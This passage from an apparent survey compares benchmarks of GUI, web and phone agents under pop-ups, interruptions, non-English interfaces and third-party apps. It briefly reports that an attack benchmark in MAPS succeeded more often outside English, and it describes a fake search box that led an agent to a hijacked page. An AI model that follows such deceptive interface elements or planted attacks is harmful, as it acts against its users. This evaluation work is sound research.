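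RealGUINoise reports a different pattern. Under visual disturbances, the three agents that choose a position on the screen lost 6.6% to 12.5% of their successes, while the three that pick an element from a list or a labelled screenshot lost 20.0% to 62.5%. OpenManus, which works from messages and the output of software tools instead of screenshots, lost only 6.2%. Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory, because the seven agents also differ in how they plan, remember and recover.

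Text pop-ups rarely misled most models in *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers froze tasks partway through, added ads, surveys or notifications to the text list of screen elements, and asked 13 models for the next action. Eleven models went wrong in about 2% of cases or fewer, and the worst, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 15%. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which pop-ups in screenshots easily distracted agents. But they tested only one step at a time, so an agent could not run out of steps, meet the same pop-up again or have to find its way back from another page.

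### A leader that fell to seventh place

A larger, text-only test gave a very different result. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites: a general store, a discussion forum, a used-car market, a railway booking service, a government services portal and an airline. They mainly compared English with four other languages, but also tested interruptions. The agents used a text browser, which shows each page as numbered links and forms. Each site has 75 text tasks, making 450 per language.

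In the interrupted version of a task, the agent must first close a cookie notice to enter the site. It then sees an ad for an app, with one link to install the app and another labelled "No thanks". If the agent follows the install link, the task ends in failure. The table shows average success rates in English, calculated from the results for each site.

| Model | No interruptions | Interruptions | Rank, without → with |
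|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 11.3% | 1 → 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 49.3% | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 64.2% | 3 → 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 32.9% | 4 → 4 |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | 14.2% | 5 → 6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.1% | 14.9% | 6 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 33.6% | 7 → 3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 12.7% | 11.1% | 8 → 8 |

With interruptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from first place to seventh, one task ahead of the weakest model. Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than half as many tasks as Gemini without interruptions, but three times as many as Gemini with them. The rank correlation between the results with and without interruptions is 0.31, compared with 0.96 between the English and Chinese tasks in SPA-Bench.

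In the other four languages, Gemini also led without interruptions but fell to between 12.9% and 20.9% with them. GPT-6 Luna came first in all five languages when interruptions were on.

In English, Gemini leads GPT-6 Luna by 2.8 points without interruptions and trails it by 52.9 points with them. By the formula in the previous section, GPT-6 Luna moves ahead once interrupted tasks exceed about 5% of the total. With 450 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the reversal is far too large to be due to chance.

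The reversal may reflect one narrow skill, however. The install link always comes first, so an agent that habitually follows the first link would fail nearly every task, however well it could use the rest of the site. On a real website, an agent that followed the link could usually press "back" and carry on. The success rates also do not distinguish agents that accepted the ad from agents that never got past the cookie notice.

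The choice of models and settings also limits how far the result generalizes. All eight models are small or lightweight, and Monjur and colleagues ran each at its lowest reasoning setting, which for Gemini and the two Luna models meant no reasoning before an answer. Larger models, or the same ones with reasoning switched on, might well not be misled by the ad. Results also varied between sites. On the government portal, GPT-6 Luna completed 38.7% of the interrupted tasks in English and 68.0% in Bengali, although it had scored 76.0% in both languages without interruptions.

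The paper is inconsistent about how often the ad appears. A figure caption has it appearing after each click on the website, while the appendix lists one cookie notice and one ad per run. The appendix is more likely to be right, because Monjur and colleagues raised the step limit by only two, just enough to close each interruption once. The number of ads affects how severe the test was, since an agent that refuses each ad 90% of the time would get past ten of them only 35% of the time.

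### Smaller changes of order

Sun and colleagues ran nine models on the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and added nine disturbances one at a time. Pop-ups caused the largest upset in the ranking. The leader, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fell from 24.2% to 10.3% and dropped to third place, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a larger model from the same family, took first place despite falling from 22.4% to 15.5%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B also lost the lead when the screen resolution changed, but kept it under the other seven disturbances, which included subtitles across the screen, a lost network connection and overlapping windows.

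Sun and colleagues give the step limit as 15 in one part of their paper and 10 in another. A pop-up uses a larger share of the shorter limit, so the size of the losses may depend on which figure is correct.

They also recovered much of the lost performance by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B further on disturbed tasks and adding a second model to watch for unexpected changes on the screen. With pop-ups, the improved agent completed 21.5% of tasks, about twice as many as before. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark, since the training used 128 of its tasks. Still, a poor result with pop-ups need not reflect a permanent weakness in a model.

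In D-GARA, Chen and colleagues tested five models on 152 tasks in eight popular Android apps, including JD.com, Weibo and Amazon. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the most tasks both with and without interruptions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each completed 105 tasks without interruptions, but with them GPT-4o completed 92 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 70. AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed more tasks than UI-TARS-1.5-72B without interruptions (91 to 77) but fewer with them (41 to 60). By the rough method used earlier for SPA-Bench, that change in the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that interruptions hurt AgentCPM-GUI-8B more.

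The D-GARA results also suggest how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 105 tasks on a clean screen and repeated 70 of those successes, or two thirds, when interrupted. But it completed 92 tasks in total with interruptions, so it must have failed 22 of those on a clean screen. Interruptions are unlikely to have helped with all 22, and it is more likely that the agent often succeeds on one try and fails on the next. If so, it would also have lost some of the other 35 successes in a second clean run, and the two-thirds figure overstates the harm done by interruptions.

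Pop-ups barely changed the ranking of models in StressWeb, where Bai and colleagues gave all eight models the same scaffold. The average score fell from 53.9% to 43.0% with pop-ups. Scores count the checkpoints passed within tasks, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so models can earn credit for unfinished tasks. The top three models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) kept their places. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to sixth, but without pop-ups it had led Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models that overtook it, by only half a point.

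In StressWeb, too, another disturbance lowered scores more than pop-ups did. The average score fell to 26.2% when buttons responded only to a double click and the page did not say so.

The table below compares the four tests that report full scores. The last column, calculated with the formula from the previous section, gives the share of interrupted tasks at which the second model named would overtake the first.

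| Test | Models | Clean leader's rank when interrupted | Rank correlation | Models that swap places | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoWAgent (English) | 8 | 7 | 0.31 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-6 Luna | 5% |
| StressWeb (pop-ups) | 8 | 1 | 0.90 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% |
| AgentHijack (pop-ups) | 9 | 3 | 0.92 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 26% |
| D-GARA | 5 | 1 | 0.87 | AgentCPM-GUI-8B, UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 42% |

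AgentHijack has the highest rank correlation in the table, even though its leader lost first place.

The models in D-GARA and AgentHijack date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well handle a simple dialog better. In RealGUINoise, however, agents running on GPT-5.5 still lost a good part of their successes.

### How realistic the interruptions are

In all these tests, an agent meets interruptions either in every task or in none. Everyday use lies in between, but none of the teams measured how often interruptions occur there, so the last column of the table is hard to apply. A person who mostly uses free apps with ads might easily pass the 5% or even the 42% mark, while someone who uses an agent only to change phone settings might stay below both.

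Chen and colleagues say that the mix of interruptions in D-GARA mirrors real use, but they cite no usage data. Network problems make up 43% of the interruptions, low-battery and similar warnings 28%, and update prompts, feedback forms and the like about 11%. The mix affects the comparison because the models had different strengths. Gemini and GPT-4o handled every permission request successfully, while UI-TARS did notably better with crashes and freezes than with other interruptions. A benchmark with more crashes and fewer network warnings could have produced different gaps between the models.

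How often interruptions occur within a task also matters. Sun and colleagues found that scores fell further with more accidental touches and minimised windows. Bai and colleagues can also adjust how often their pop-ups appear, but they report results only at a moderate level. A different level could have produced larger or smaller losses and changed how the agents ranked.

The interruptions are mostly imitations. In D-GARA, they come from a separate app that displays dialogs over the real apps. Bai and colleagues generated their websites with software, then checked them by hand. In LoWAgent, the links in each notice get new random addresses on every visit, so an agent cannot bypass the notice by going straight to the page it wants. This makes the test stricter than many real sites, where a cookie banner often leaves the page usable.

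Some of the 42 disturbances in RealGUINoise, such as fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails, resemble manipulative web design more than ordinary interruptions like an update notice or a phone call. In one example that Wu and colleagues describe, an agent had to look up the calories in a food. On the clean page, it read the answer, 100, from the search results. On the disturbed page, it typed its question into a fake search box, pressed the search icon when nothing happened, and landed on the "hijacked" page. It went back but finished without an answer. People do meet such traps online, but a benchmark with many of them measures resistance to deception as well as the ability to work through interruptions.

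In a pilot study by Wu and colleagues, however, human testers completed all the sampled disturbed tasks within the ten-step limit. People also got perfect scores in StressWeb, so it is unlikely that the interruptions made the tasks impossible.

Another approach is to use apps that already have plenty of ads. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes its noisy phone tasks from such apps, with pop-ups, video ads and links that lead elsewhere. Every model chose the right action less often in these tasks. The interruptions are real, but the agents moved through stored screens rather than a live app, and the results measure accuracy per step. A small drop in accuracy per step can cause many failed tasks. For example, an agent that cannot recover from mistakes completes an eight-step task about 66% of the time if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and about 43% of the time if it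 gets each step right 90% of the time.

Live websites provide the most natural interruptions, but researchers can't control them. BrowserArena, which Anupam and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests agents on a wide range of real websites, and Monjur and colleagues cite it to support their view that interruptions are common on such sites. In a comparison of benchmarks, Bai and colleagues list BrowserArena as realistic, but not as repeatable or able to introduce interruptions on purpose. One agent may encounter two ads on a live site while another encounters none, so researchers would need many runs to tell whether a difference in results comes from the agents or the ads.

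## Interfaces and instructions in languages other than English

The effect of language is harder to isolate than the effect of a pop-up, because "non-English" can mean that the instruction is in another language, that the buttons and menus are, or that the apps were made for another country. Someone in Cairo might ask in Arabic for help with a laptop whose menus are in English. Someone in Shanghai might use Chinese for both, in apps that few people outside China have installed. An agent could work well for one of these users and badly for the other.

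SPA-Bench changes all three at once. Several later tests change only the language, not the apps or websites. In most of them, agents do worse in languages other than English but rank in nearly the same order, though the gaps between them can change a great deal.

### Where an agent can fail

An agent may miss part of a request. In an example from LoWAgent, the set of six websites that Monjur and colleagues built, an agent had to choose a product within a price limit. In English, it applied the site's price filter and chose a valid item. In Bengali, it searched for the right product but skipped the filter and chose an item outside the limit.

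When only the instruction is in another language, the agent also has to match the instruction to on-screen text in a different language. An agent asked in Chinese to open the settings has to look for a button labelled "Settings". It also has to decide which language to type into a search box.

A translated interface also requires an agent that works from screenshots to read the script, and the layout may change too. Because Arabic runs from right to left, the Arabic version of macOS mirrors the layout, so controls normally on the left appear on the right. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025) found in *macOSWorld* that Anthropic's computer-use agent sometimes clicked where a control would be in the unmirrored layout. An agent that picks elements from a text list avoids these misplaced clicks but still has to understand the words.

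Typing can fail even when the agent has chosen the right text. People often enter Chinese by typing Latin letters that an input method turns into characters, so a tool that sends plain keystrokes may produce the wrong text. Some tests skip this step. In LoWAgent, the agent names a form's fields and their values, and the software fills them in without a keyboard.

Numbers and names also cause problems. Most of the Bengali, Hindi and Urdu sites in LoWAgent show local digits, and the Bengali four (৪) looks much like an 8. Monjur and colleagues convert digits to one format before checking an answer, because a correct price could otherwise be marked wrong. They spell many names of people and places by sound in the local script but leave usernames, passwords, coupon codes and brand names unchanged. An agent may therefore have to work in two scripts within one task.

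A different set of apps can change the layout, the number of ads and the local customs that a task assumes, all at once. *WorldBench* (2026) deliberately varies the setting, with 1,600 tasks in seven languages and eight cultures. A low score on such a test is useful to people who live in that setting, but it doesn't show whether the agent struggled with the language or with something else.

### Why SPA-Bench cannot isolate language

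In SPA-Bench, no agent attempted the same task in the same app in both English and Chinese, so the lower Chinese scores could come from the models' weaker Chinese or from the busier, more ad-filled apps. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to both. Their automatic judge was also somewhat less accurate on the Chinese tasks.

Input per step was 11% to 12% higher for T3A and MobileAgentV2 in Chinese apps. Those apps might put more on each screen, or the increase might come from how models split text into tokens, which differs between Chinese and English. Even an identical screen could produce a different token count in each language.

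To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare the same app in different languages, then different apps in the same language. The tests below make the first comparison.

### The same websites in five languages

Each of LoWAgent's six sites runs on the same code in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The records, tasks and correct end states are also the same across languages, although most sites convert prices to the local currency. Monjur and colleagues used Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 to help with the translation, and native speakers reviewed the translations. The table shows success rates on the 450 text tasks without pop-ups, with the change from English in percentage points.

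| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 82.7% (−3.7) | 84.9% (−1.5) | 82.4% (−4.0) | 79.1% (−7.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.0% (−7.3) | 78.7% (−6.6) | 76.0% (−9.3) | 68.7% (−16.6) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 72.4% (−11.2) | 74.7% (−8.9) | 68.0% (−15.6) | 68.9% (−14.7) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 49.8% (−14.4) | 53.8% (−10.4) | 49.1% (−15.1) | 30.9% (−33.3) |
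| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | 43.1% (−9.8) | 40.7% (−12.2) | 41.8% (−11.1) | 34.2% (−18.7) |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.1% | 32.0% (−13.1) | 36.4% (−8.7) | 33.3% (−11.8) | 29.3% (−15.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 24.9% (−16.0) | 29.3% (−11.6) | 28.2% (−12.7) | 6.4% (−34.5) |
| Gemma3-4B | 12.7% | 10.9% (−1.8) | 12.7% (0.0) | 8.0% (−4.7) | 6.0% (−6.7) |

The eight models rank in the same order in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. In Amharic, two pairs of adjacent models swap, but the rank correlation with English is still 0.95. Pop-ups on the same sites change the ranking far more, dropping Gemini from first place to seventh.

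One of the two swaps means very little, because GPT-6 Luna passes GPT-5.6 Luna in Amharic by a single task, 310 to 309. In the other, GPT-OSS-20B leads Gemma3-27B by 51 tasks in English and trails it by 15 in Amharic. By the earlier formula, Gemma3-27B moves ahead once Amharic tasks make up more than 77% of the total. The change in the gap is about 3.3 standard errors, so Amharic almost certainly hurts GPT-OSS-20B more. It is less certain that Gemma3-27B is the better of the two in Amharic, because its lead there is only about one standard error.

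The gaps between models change more across languages than their order does. Gemini leads GPT-6 Luna by 2.8 points in English, which looks close to a tie, but by 14.4 points in Urdu. Someone choosing between them for Urdu speakers would pick the right model from the English results but might think the choice hardly mattered.

GPT-6 Luna completed 70 fewer tasks in Urdu than in English. Half of that drop came from the general store, where it went from 68 of 75 tasks to 33. On the discussion forum, it completed 65 tasks in each language. Unfamiliar digits might explain some of the trouble in the store, but they can't explain all of it, because GPT-6 Luna completed only 36 tasks in the Amharic store, which uses Western digits.

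In the text tasks, the agents read the pages through a text browser, so the ornate script and right-to-left layout of the Urdu sites don't affect their input. Monjur and colleagues also gave the models 150 visual tasks per language, with a reference image and a screenshot of each page. All the models scored lower on these than on the text tasks, and Gemini completed only about 60% of them in English. The open-source models' scores again fell more outside English than the other models' scores did.

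Monjur and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B on 450 of the task instances, split evenly across the five languages, and tested them on the rest. Scores rose by around 5% overall, with smaller gains in English than in the other four languages. If the models had only become familiar with the websites, English scores should have risen about as much as the others, so some of the original gap probably came from a lack of practice in the other four.

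X-WebAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers more languages but only one kind of site. According to Monjur and colleagues, it has 2,800 instructions in 14 languages for a single shopping environment. The products and interface are also in each language. Shopping sites may not represent other sites well. In LoWAgent, both Luna models lost more tasks on the store than on any other site in Urdu and Amharic, while Gemini lost only one task there in Urdu. A shopping-only test would have made the Luna models look worse at Urdu than they are across all six sites.

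### The same Mac in five languages

In macOSWorld, agents see only screenshots and operate a real Mac system with a mouse and keyboard. Yang and colleagues wrote 202 tasks in 30 apps, such as Pages, Numbers and Keynote, and set both the instruction and the system to English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese or Russian. Only 171 of the tasks exist in all five languages, because the video editor iMovie has no Arabic version and the programming tool Xcode comes only in English. Yang and colleagues leave out the other 31 when comparing languages. Agents did poorly on those tasks, so including them only in English would have lowered the English scores and made the drop from English to other languages look smaller.

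| Agent | English | Russian | Japanese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer-use agent | 44.4% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI computer-use agent | 33.3% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 19.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 5.3% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 2.3% |

A sixth agent, ShowUI, never completed more than three tasks in any language.

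Claude's agent leads OpenAI's by 19 tasks in English and trails it by three in Chinese. In a mix of the two languages, OpenAI's agent would lead if more than 86% of the tasks were in Chinese. The change in the gap between English and Chinese is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be partly luck. But Claude's lead also shrinks in Russian, Japanese and Arabic. It averages 1.3 points across the four non-English languages, compared with 11.1 in English. An English-only test would have suggested a clear winner, even though the two agents were nearly level on average in the other languages.

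Arabic caused the largest average loss, 28.8% of the English score. Losses varied widely between agents. OpenAI's agent lost 16% of its successes and GPT-4o lost 67%, though GPT-4o had only 15 successes in English. In one task, OpenAI's agent easily created a user account in English but couldn't open the settings in Arabic. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the losses of OpenAI's agent to trouble finding the right place on the screen, while Claude's agent also planned less well.

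Some of the loss may come from how the instructions were translated. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate them, then translated them back into English with Google Translate and checked that the meaning matched. This check catches gross errors but not phrasing that a native speaker would find odd. They also report that agents can do even worse when the instruction and the system are in different languages, as when a Chinese engineer helps a customer whose computer is in Arabic.

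On the same apps, GPT-4o completed 15 tasks in English and 11 in Chinese, a loss of 27%. The GPT-4o agents in SPA-Bench had a similar loss of 25%, so language alone might explain that whole loss. But a difference of four tasks is weak evidence, and Gemini lost only 13% in Chinese, while OpenAI's agent lost nothing.

Even when a benchmark offers several languages, a paper may report results for only some of them. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which trains an agent on artificial examples, reports macOSWorld scores only for English instructions and an English interface.

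### Reading matched screens

*MPR-GUI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects that even in macOSWorld, a change of language can alter the layout and the steps a task needs. Its own test, MPR-GUI-Bench, uses matching phone and tablet screenshots in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. Models answer 12,936 four-option multiple-choice questions about what an element does, where it is, or what the user is trying to achieve.

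Six of the seven models in the main comparison scored highest in English, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in Chinese. Thai was the weakest language for five models and Japanese for the other two. The overall score, which weights question types by difficulty, fell from English to Thai by 4.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 16.7 points for InternVL2.5-8B.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy were on questions about position. When asked where one element was relative to another, InternVL2.5-8B was 82.0% accurate in English but 38.3% accurate in Thai, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy was higher for choosing the right way to operate an element, at 92.1% in English and 72.7% in Thai. An agent with this weakness might interpret a Thai button correctly but tap the wrong place.

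Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.9 points in English but fell behind it in three of the five other languages (French, Russian and Japanese), by as much as 9.5 points in Japanese. But Gemini's results were erratic. On questions about what an element does, it scored 85.0% in English, 81.6% in Thai and only 53.4% in Japanese. Most other models scored lower in Thai than in Japanese, so Gemini's low Japanese score may reflect something other than a general weakness in reading non-English screens.

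Chen, Li and colleagues partly reversed the losses without retraining a model. They shifted its internal activity on other languages towards its activity on the matching English input, and scores outside English rose by an average of 6.5%. The models therefore seem to have already had some of the needed skill but used it less well in other languages. However, the models only had to choose one of four answers, which is very different from completing a task.

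### Changing only the instruction

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated the instructions of four existing benchmarks into eleven languages and left the tools, code and documents in English. They tested one agent on each benchmark, three times per language. On GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that need web browsing and other tools, the agent's success rate fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages. On 140 mathematics problems and 100 software repairs, the average drop was at most 1.3 points.

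Hofman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the input they had translated. Software repair tasks consist largely of code, and mathematics problems contain many formulas, both of which they left unchanged. When they ran the GAIA agent on the mathematics problems, its loss also nearly vanished, which suggests that the tasks mattered more than the agent. The type of task can therefore determine whether adding a missing language changes the scores.

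Faulty translations cannot account for most of the GAIA loss. Native speakers judged 94.2% of a sample of the translations good enough to answer from. If the faulty translations were spread evenly and agents failed every task that had one, the average score would drop by less than three points. The observed drop was 11.6 points. In another test, Hofman and colleagues translated the instructions back into English before giving them to the agent, which raised the average to 42% and recovered about half of the loss. A scaffold with a translation step could therefore narrow the gap between two agents even if their base models stayed the same.

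The fourth benchmark measures how often attackers can make an agent misbehave. They succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% in the other languages, so an English-only test can overstate an agent's safety as well as its ability.

Phone agents have had a much smaller test of this kind. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took 20 tasks in open-source Android apps and changed one thing at a time. In one version, only the instructions were in Chinese. The average success rate of the nine agents barely changed, from 19.4% to 18.9%. Four agents did better in Chinese, three did the same, and two did worse.

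GPT-5.1's score changed the most, falling from eight completed tasks to three and from first place to a tie for sixth. It planned the steps while a smaller model located the elements on the screen. Gemini 3 Pro, working with the same smaller model, completed seven tasks in each language, so the problem was probably in GPT-5.1's planning or in how it passed instructions to the smaller model.

With 20 tasks, though, each one is worth five points. Even if GPT-5.1's three successes in Chinese were all among the eight tasks it originally completed, chance alone would produce a change this one-sided about 6% of the time. Rewording the English instructions without changing their meaning changed Gemini 3 Pro's score by two tasks, and most of the differences between English and Chinese here are no larger than that.

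*WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of office work across several Windows programs, also varies the language of the instruction but mostly keeps the interface in one language, which the paper lists as a limitation. However, tests that vary only the instruction language are the closest match for people who use English software and give requests in their own language.

### Translating one layer at a time

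The tests so far change either the instruction or nearly everything the agent sees. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) compares several stages in between. Its agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an order, rather than by operating a screen. The languages are Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino.

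| What is in the other language | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all English) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The descriptions of the tools | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, company policies and database | 51% |

Translating only the conversation made almost no difference. Performance fell more when the information the agent had to work with was also in the other language. This is some reason to doubt that a test with translated instructions and an English interface can predict how agents will do on a fully translated phone.

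The third row is hard to compare with the others because it covers only two of the three agents. In English, the three agents scored 75%, 66% and 45%. Depending on which agent is missing, the English average for the other two would be between about 56% and 71%, so translating the tool descriptions could have lowered the average by as little as about one point or by more than 15.

Translation errors may have added to the loss in the last row. When Nguyen and colleagues checked their translated shop, 2,849 of 14,890 ordered items had different names in the order and the catalogue. An agent could fail to match the two even if it understood the language. They later corrected the names, but their experiments used the uncorrected version. The shop was the hardest of the three businesses for every agent when everything was translated. The mismatches don't explain the whole loss, since Vietnamese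 had 820 and Filipino only 140, but overall success in the two languages was nearly the same (52% and 51%).

The simulated customers also made serious mistakes more often in the translated versions, so the agents did not cause all of the drop in success.

Across the three businesses and three agents, success in English correlated with success in each of the other languages at 0.90 to 0.96. The strongest agent in English, Kimi-K2.5, was also the strongest in the fully translated version. Results for a single business were less predictable. Qwen3-235B did best in the shop when everything was in English (59%) and worst there when everything was translated (25%).

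### Even and uneven losses

An English ranking is most reliable as a guide to another language when all the agents' scores drop by a similar amount in that language. In LoWAgent, Hindi comes closest to this. Six of the eight models lost between 6.6 and 12.2 points, and the other two lost less. In Amharic, the losses ranged from 6.7 to 34.5 points. Relative to their English success rates, Gemini lost 8% in Amharic and Llama-3.1-8B lost 84%. Models have probably been trained on much less Amharic than Hindi, and some developers may have included more Amharic than others.

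Losses in points can mislead when the starting scores are far apart. Gemma3-4B lost only 6.7 points in Amharic, the smallest loss of any model, but its starting score was only 12.7, so its successes fell by about half.

Whether newer models have narrowed the gap depends on which models are compared. In LoWAgent, the three closed models lost less than GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B in Bengali, Hindi and Amharic, but in Urdu GPT-6 Luna lost more than either. GPT-6 Luna also lost more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, and only slightly less in Amharic. In MPR-GUI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the older and smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash in every language, but it lost an average of 10.0 points outside English, compared with 2.5 for 1.5 Flash.

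Newer models can also raise every score without closing the gap. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the original base models in MAPS with GPT-5-mini, overall performance improved, but the loss on GAIA shrank only from 12 points to 10.

None of these tests compares successive releases of a company's strongest models. The most recent, LoWAgent, used small or lightweight models at their lowest reasoning settings. The strongest current agents' scores might drop much less in Amharic or Urdu, but a high score in English is not enough to show this.

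## Third-party apps

To score an agent, researchers have to check whether it finished the task. This is easy in some apps and nearly impossible in others, so ease of checking has largely determined which apps agents are tested on. Benchmarks include many system and open-source apps but few of the shopping, banking and messaging apps that people use every day.

When researchers moved agents from AndroidWorld to tests with other apps, success rates often fell by tens of percentage points. The tasks in those tests were also longer and harder, and most of the evidence suggests that this, rather than the change of apps, explains the drop.

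### How checking selects the apps

AndroidWorld checks results on the phone itself and resets the phone before each task, so its apps must keep their data there, where the benchmark can read and restore it. System apps and many open-source apps meet this condition. AndroidWorld takes its open-source apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android software, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026).

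Suppose the task is to put a kettle in the basket of a commercial shopping app. The company's servers store the basket, so researchers cannot look it up on the phone or empty it by resetting the phone. The account needs a password and perhaps a code sent by text message. A week later, the shop may have moved the basket button, sold out of the kettle, or changed its suggestions based on what the last agent viewed. Some apps also draw their screens in a way that leaves few entries in the accessibility tree, which disadvantages agents that rely on it.

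Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared earlier benchmarks on this point in *MobileWorld*. The table shows some of those benchmarks, with the paper's counts.

| Benchmark | Apps | Tasks | Has apps that need an outside account or server | Checks results by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 20 | 116 | no | yes |
| AndroidLab | 9 | 138 | no | yes |
| MobileAgentBench | 10 | 100 | no | yes |
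| Android Agent Arena (A3) | 20 | 201 | yes | no |
| ProBench | 34 | 200 | yes | no |
| AndroidDaily | 48 | 235 | yes | no |
| MobileWorld | 20 | 201 | yes | yes |

No earlier benchmark has a "yes" in both columns. Those with commercial apps usually have a language model judge success from screenshots, and such judges make mistakes. MobileWorld avoids this problem by running its own copies of open-source apps that resemble commercial ones, such as Mattermost in place of Slack and Mastodon in place of X. For example, when the task is to reply to a post about moussaka, MobileWorld checks Mastodon's database for the reply.

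About 95% of MobileWorld's tasks involve third-party apps, but not the commercial apps on most people's phones. AndroidWorld already used third-party apps, with 14 of its 20 apps coming from outside developers. MobileWorld mainly adds new kinds of app, for shopping, social media and workplace chat.

Even benchmarks that use real commercial apps can leave out tasks that are hard to test reliably. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, introduces MobileWorld-Real, a set of 409 tasks in 104 apps on physical phones. The team avoided tasks that depend on a past order, the contents of a shopping cart or a particular bank card, because it could not reliably restore those conditions between runs. For example, a task like returning shoes bought last week would be hard to include.

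Apps with readable storage are easy to check, but an agent can also use that storage to bypass their screens. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested coding agents that control the phone by typing commands. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks this way, slightly more than the 69.3% completed by GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model trained to operate screens. The paper puts the ceiling for command-line agents at 88.8% on AndroidWorld and 86.3% on MobileWorld. These scores may not carry over to commercial apps, because ordinary phones don't let other software read an app's private files, and data kept on a company's server, such as a shopping basket, isn't on the phone.

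### AndroidWorld from 31% to 100%

M3A completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks in the benchmark's original paper. By August 2025, *K^2-Agent* (2026) had reached 76.7%, the highest score on the public leaderboard among agents that used only screenshots and open models. Kong and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that leading systems had passed 90%. Two months later, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that completed all 116 tasks, compared with 80% for people. The system divides the work among six specialised agents and guards against failures such as typed text that never appears and actions repeated in a loop.

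Other teams could not always reproduce the highest scores. FinalRun's developers reported 97.4%, but when *AndroidFlux* (2026) re-ran the agent, it completed 83 tasks (71.6%). In *Coati* (2026), which tested several agents under identical conditions, FinalRun scored 59.9%. The re-runs may have used a different version or base model, so they do not prove that the original figure was wrong, but they show that a published score may apply only to one configuration. *Coati*'s own agent averaged 86.5% over three runs, with scores ranging from 82.8% to 89.7%.

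Re-runs can also score higher than the reported result. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's developers reported 69.4%, and in two re-runs for *AndroidFlux* the model completed 88 tasks (75.9%) and 77 tasks (66.4%).

Because the 20 apps never change, developers can also prepare an agent for them. *AndroidFlux* describes FinalRun as M3A with added knowledge of the apps. Instructions on where to find a calendar app's menus would help an agent on AndroidWorld but not in apps the instructions don't cover. A genuine score above 90% can therefore be a poor guide to how the agent would do with unfamiliar apps.

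### The drop on MobileWorld

The best system that Kong and colleagues tested completed 51.7% of MobileWorld's 201 tasks. It used GPT-5 to plan and a smaller model, UI-Ins-7B, to locate elements on the screen. The systems that scored above 90% on AndroidWorld were different, so the gap of about 40 points is not a drop in any single agent's score.

MobileWorld also includes two kinds of task that AndroidWorld lacks. In 45 tasks, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information, such as an email address. In another 40, it can call outside software tools. On the remaining 116 tasks, which need only the screen, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.6% and GPT-5 scored 54.0%, each paired with the same smaller model. On the tasks that require asking the user, Gemini scored 24.4% and GPT-5 scored 62.2%. GPT-5 came first overall, so which model ranked higher depended on the types of task included.

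GPT-5's scores on the three parts imply an overall score of about 55%, which doesn't quite match its reported overall score. The part scores may exclude some tasks that count as failures in the overall score.

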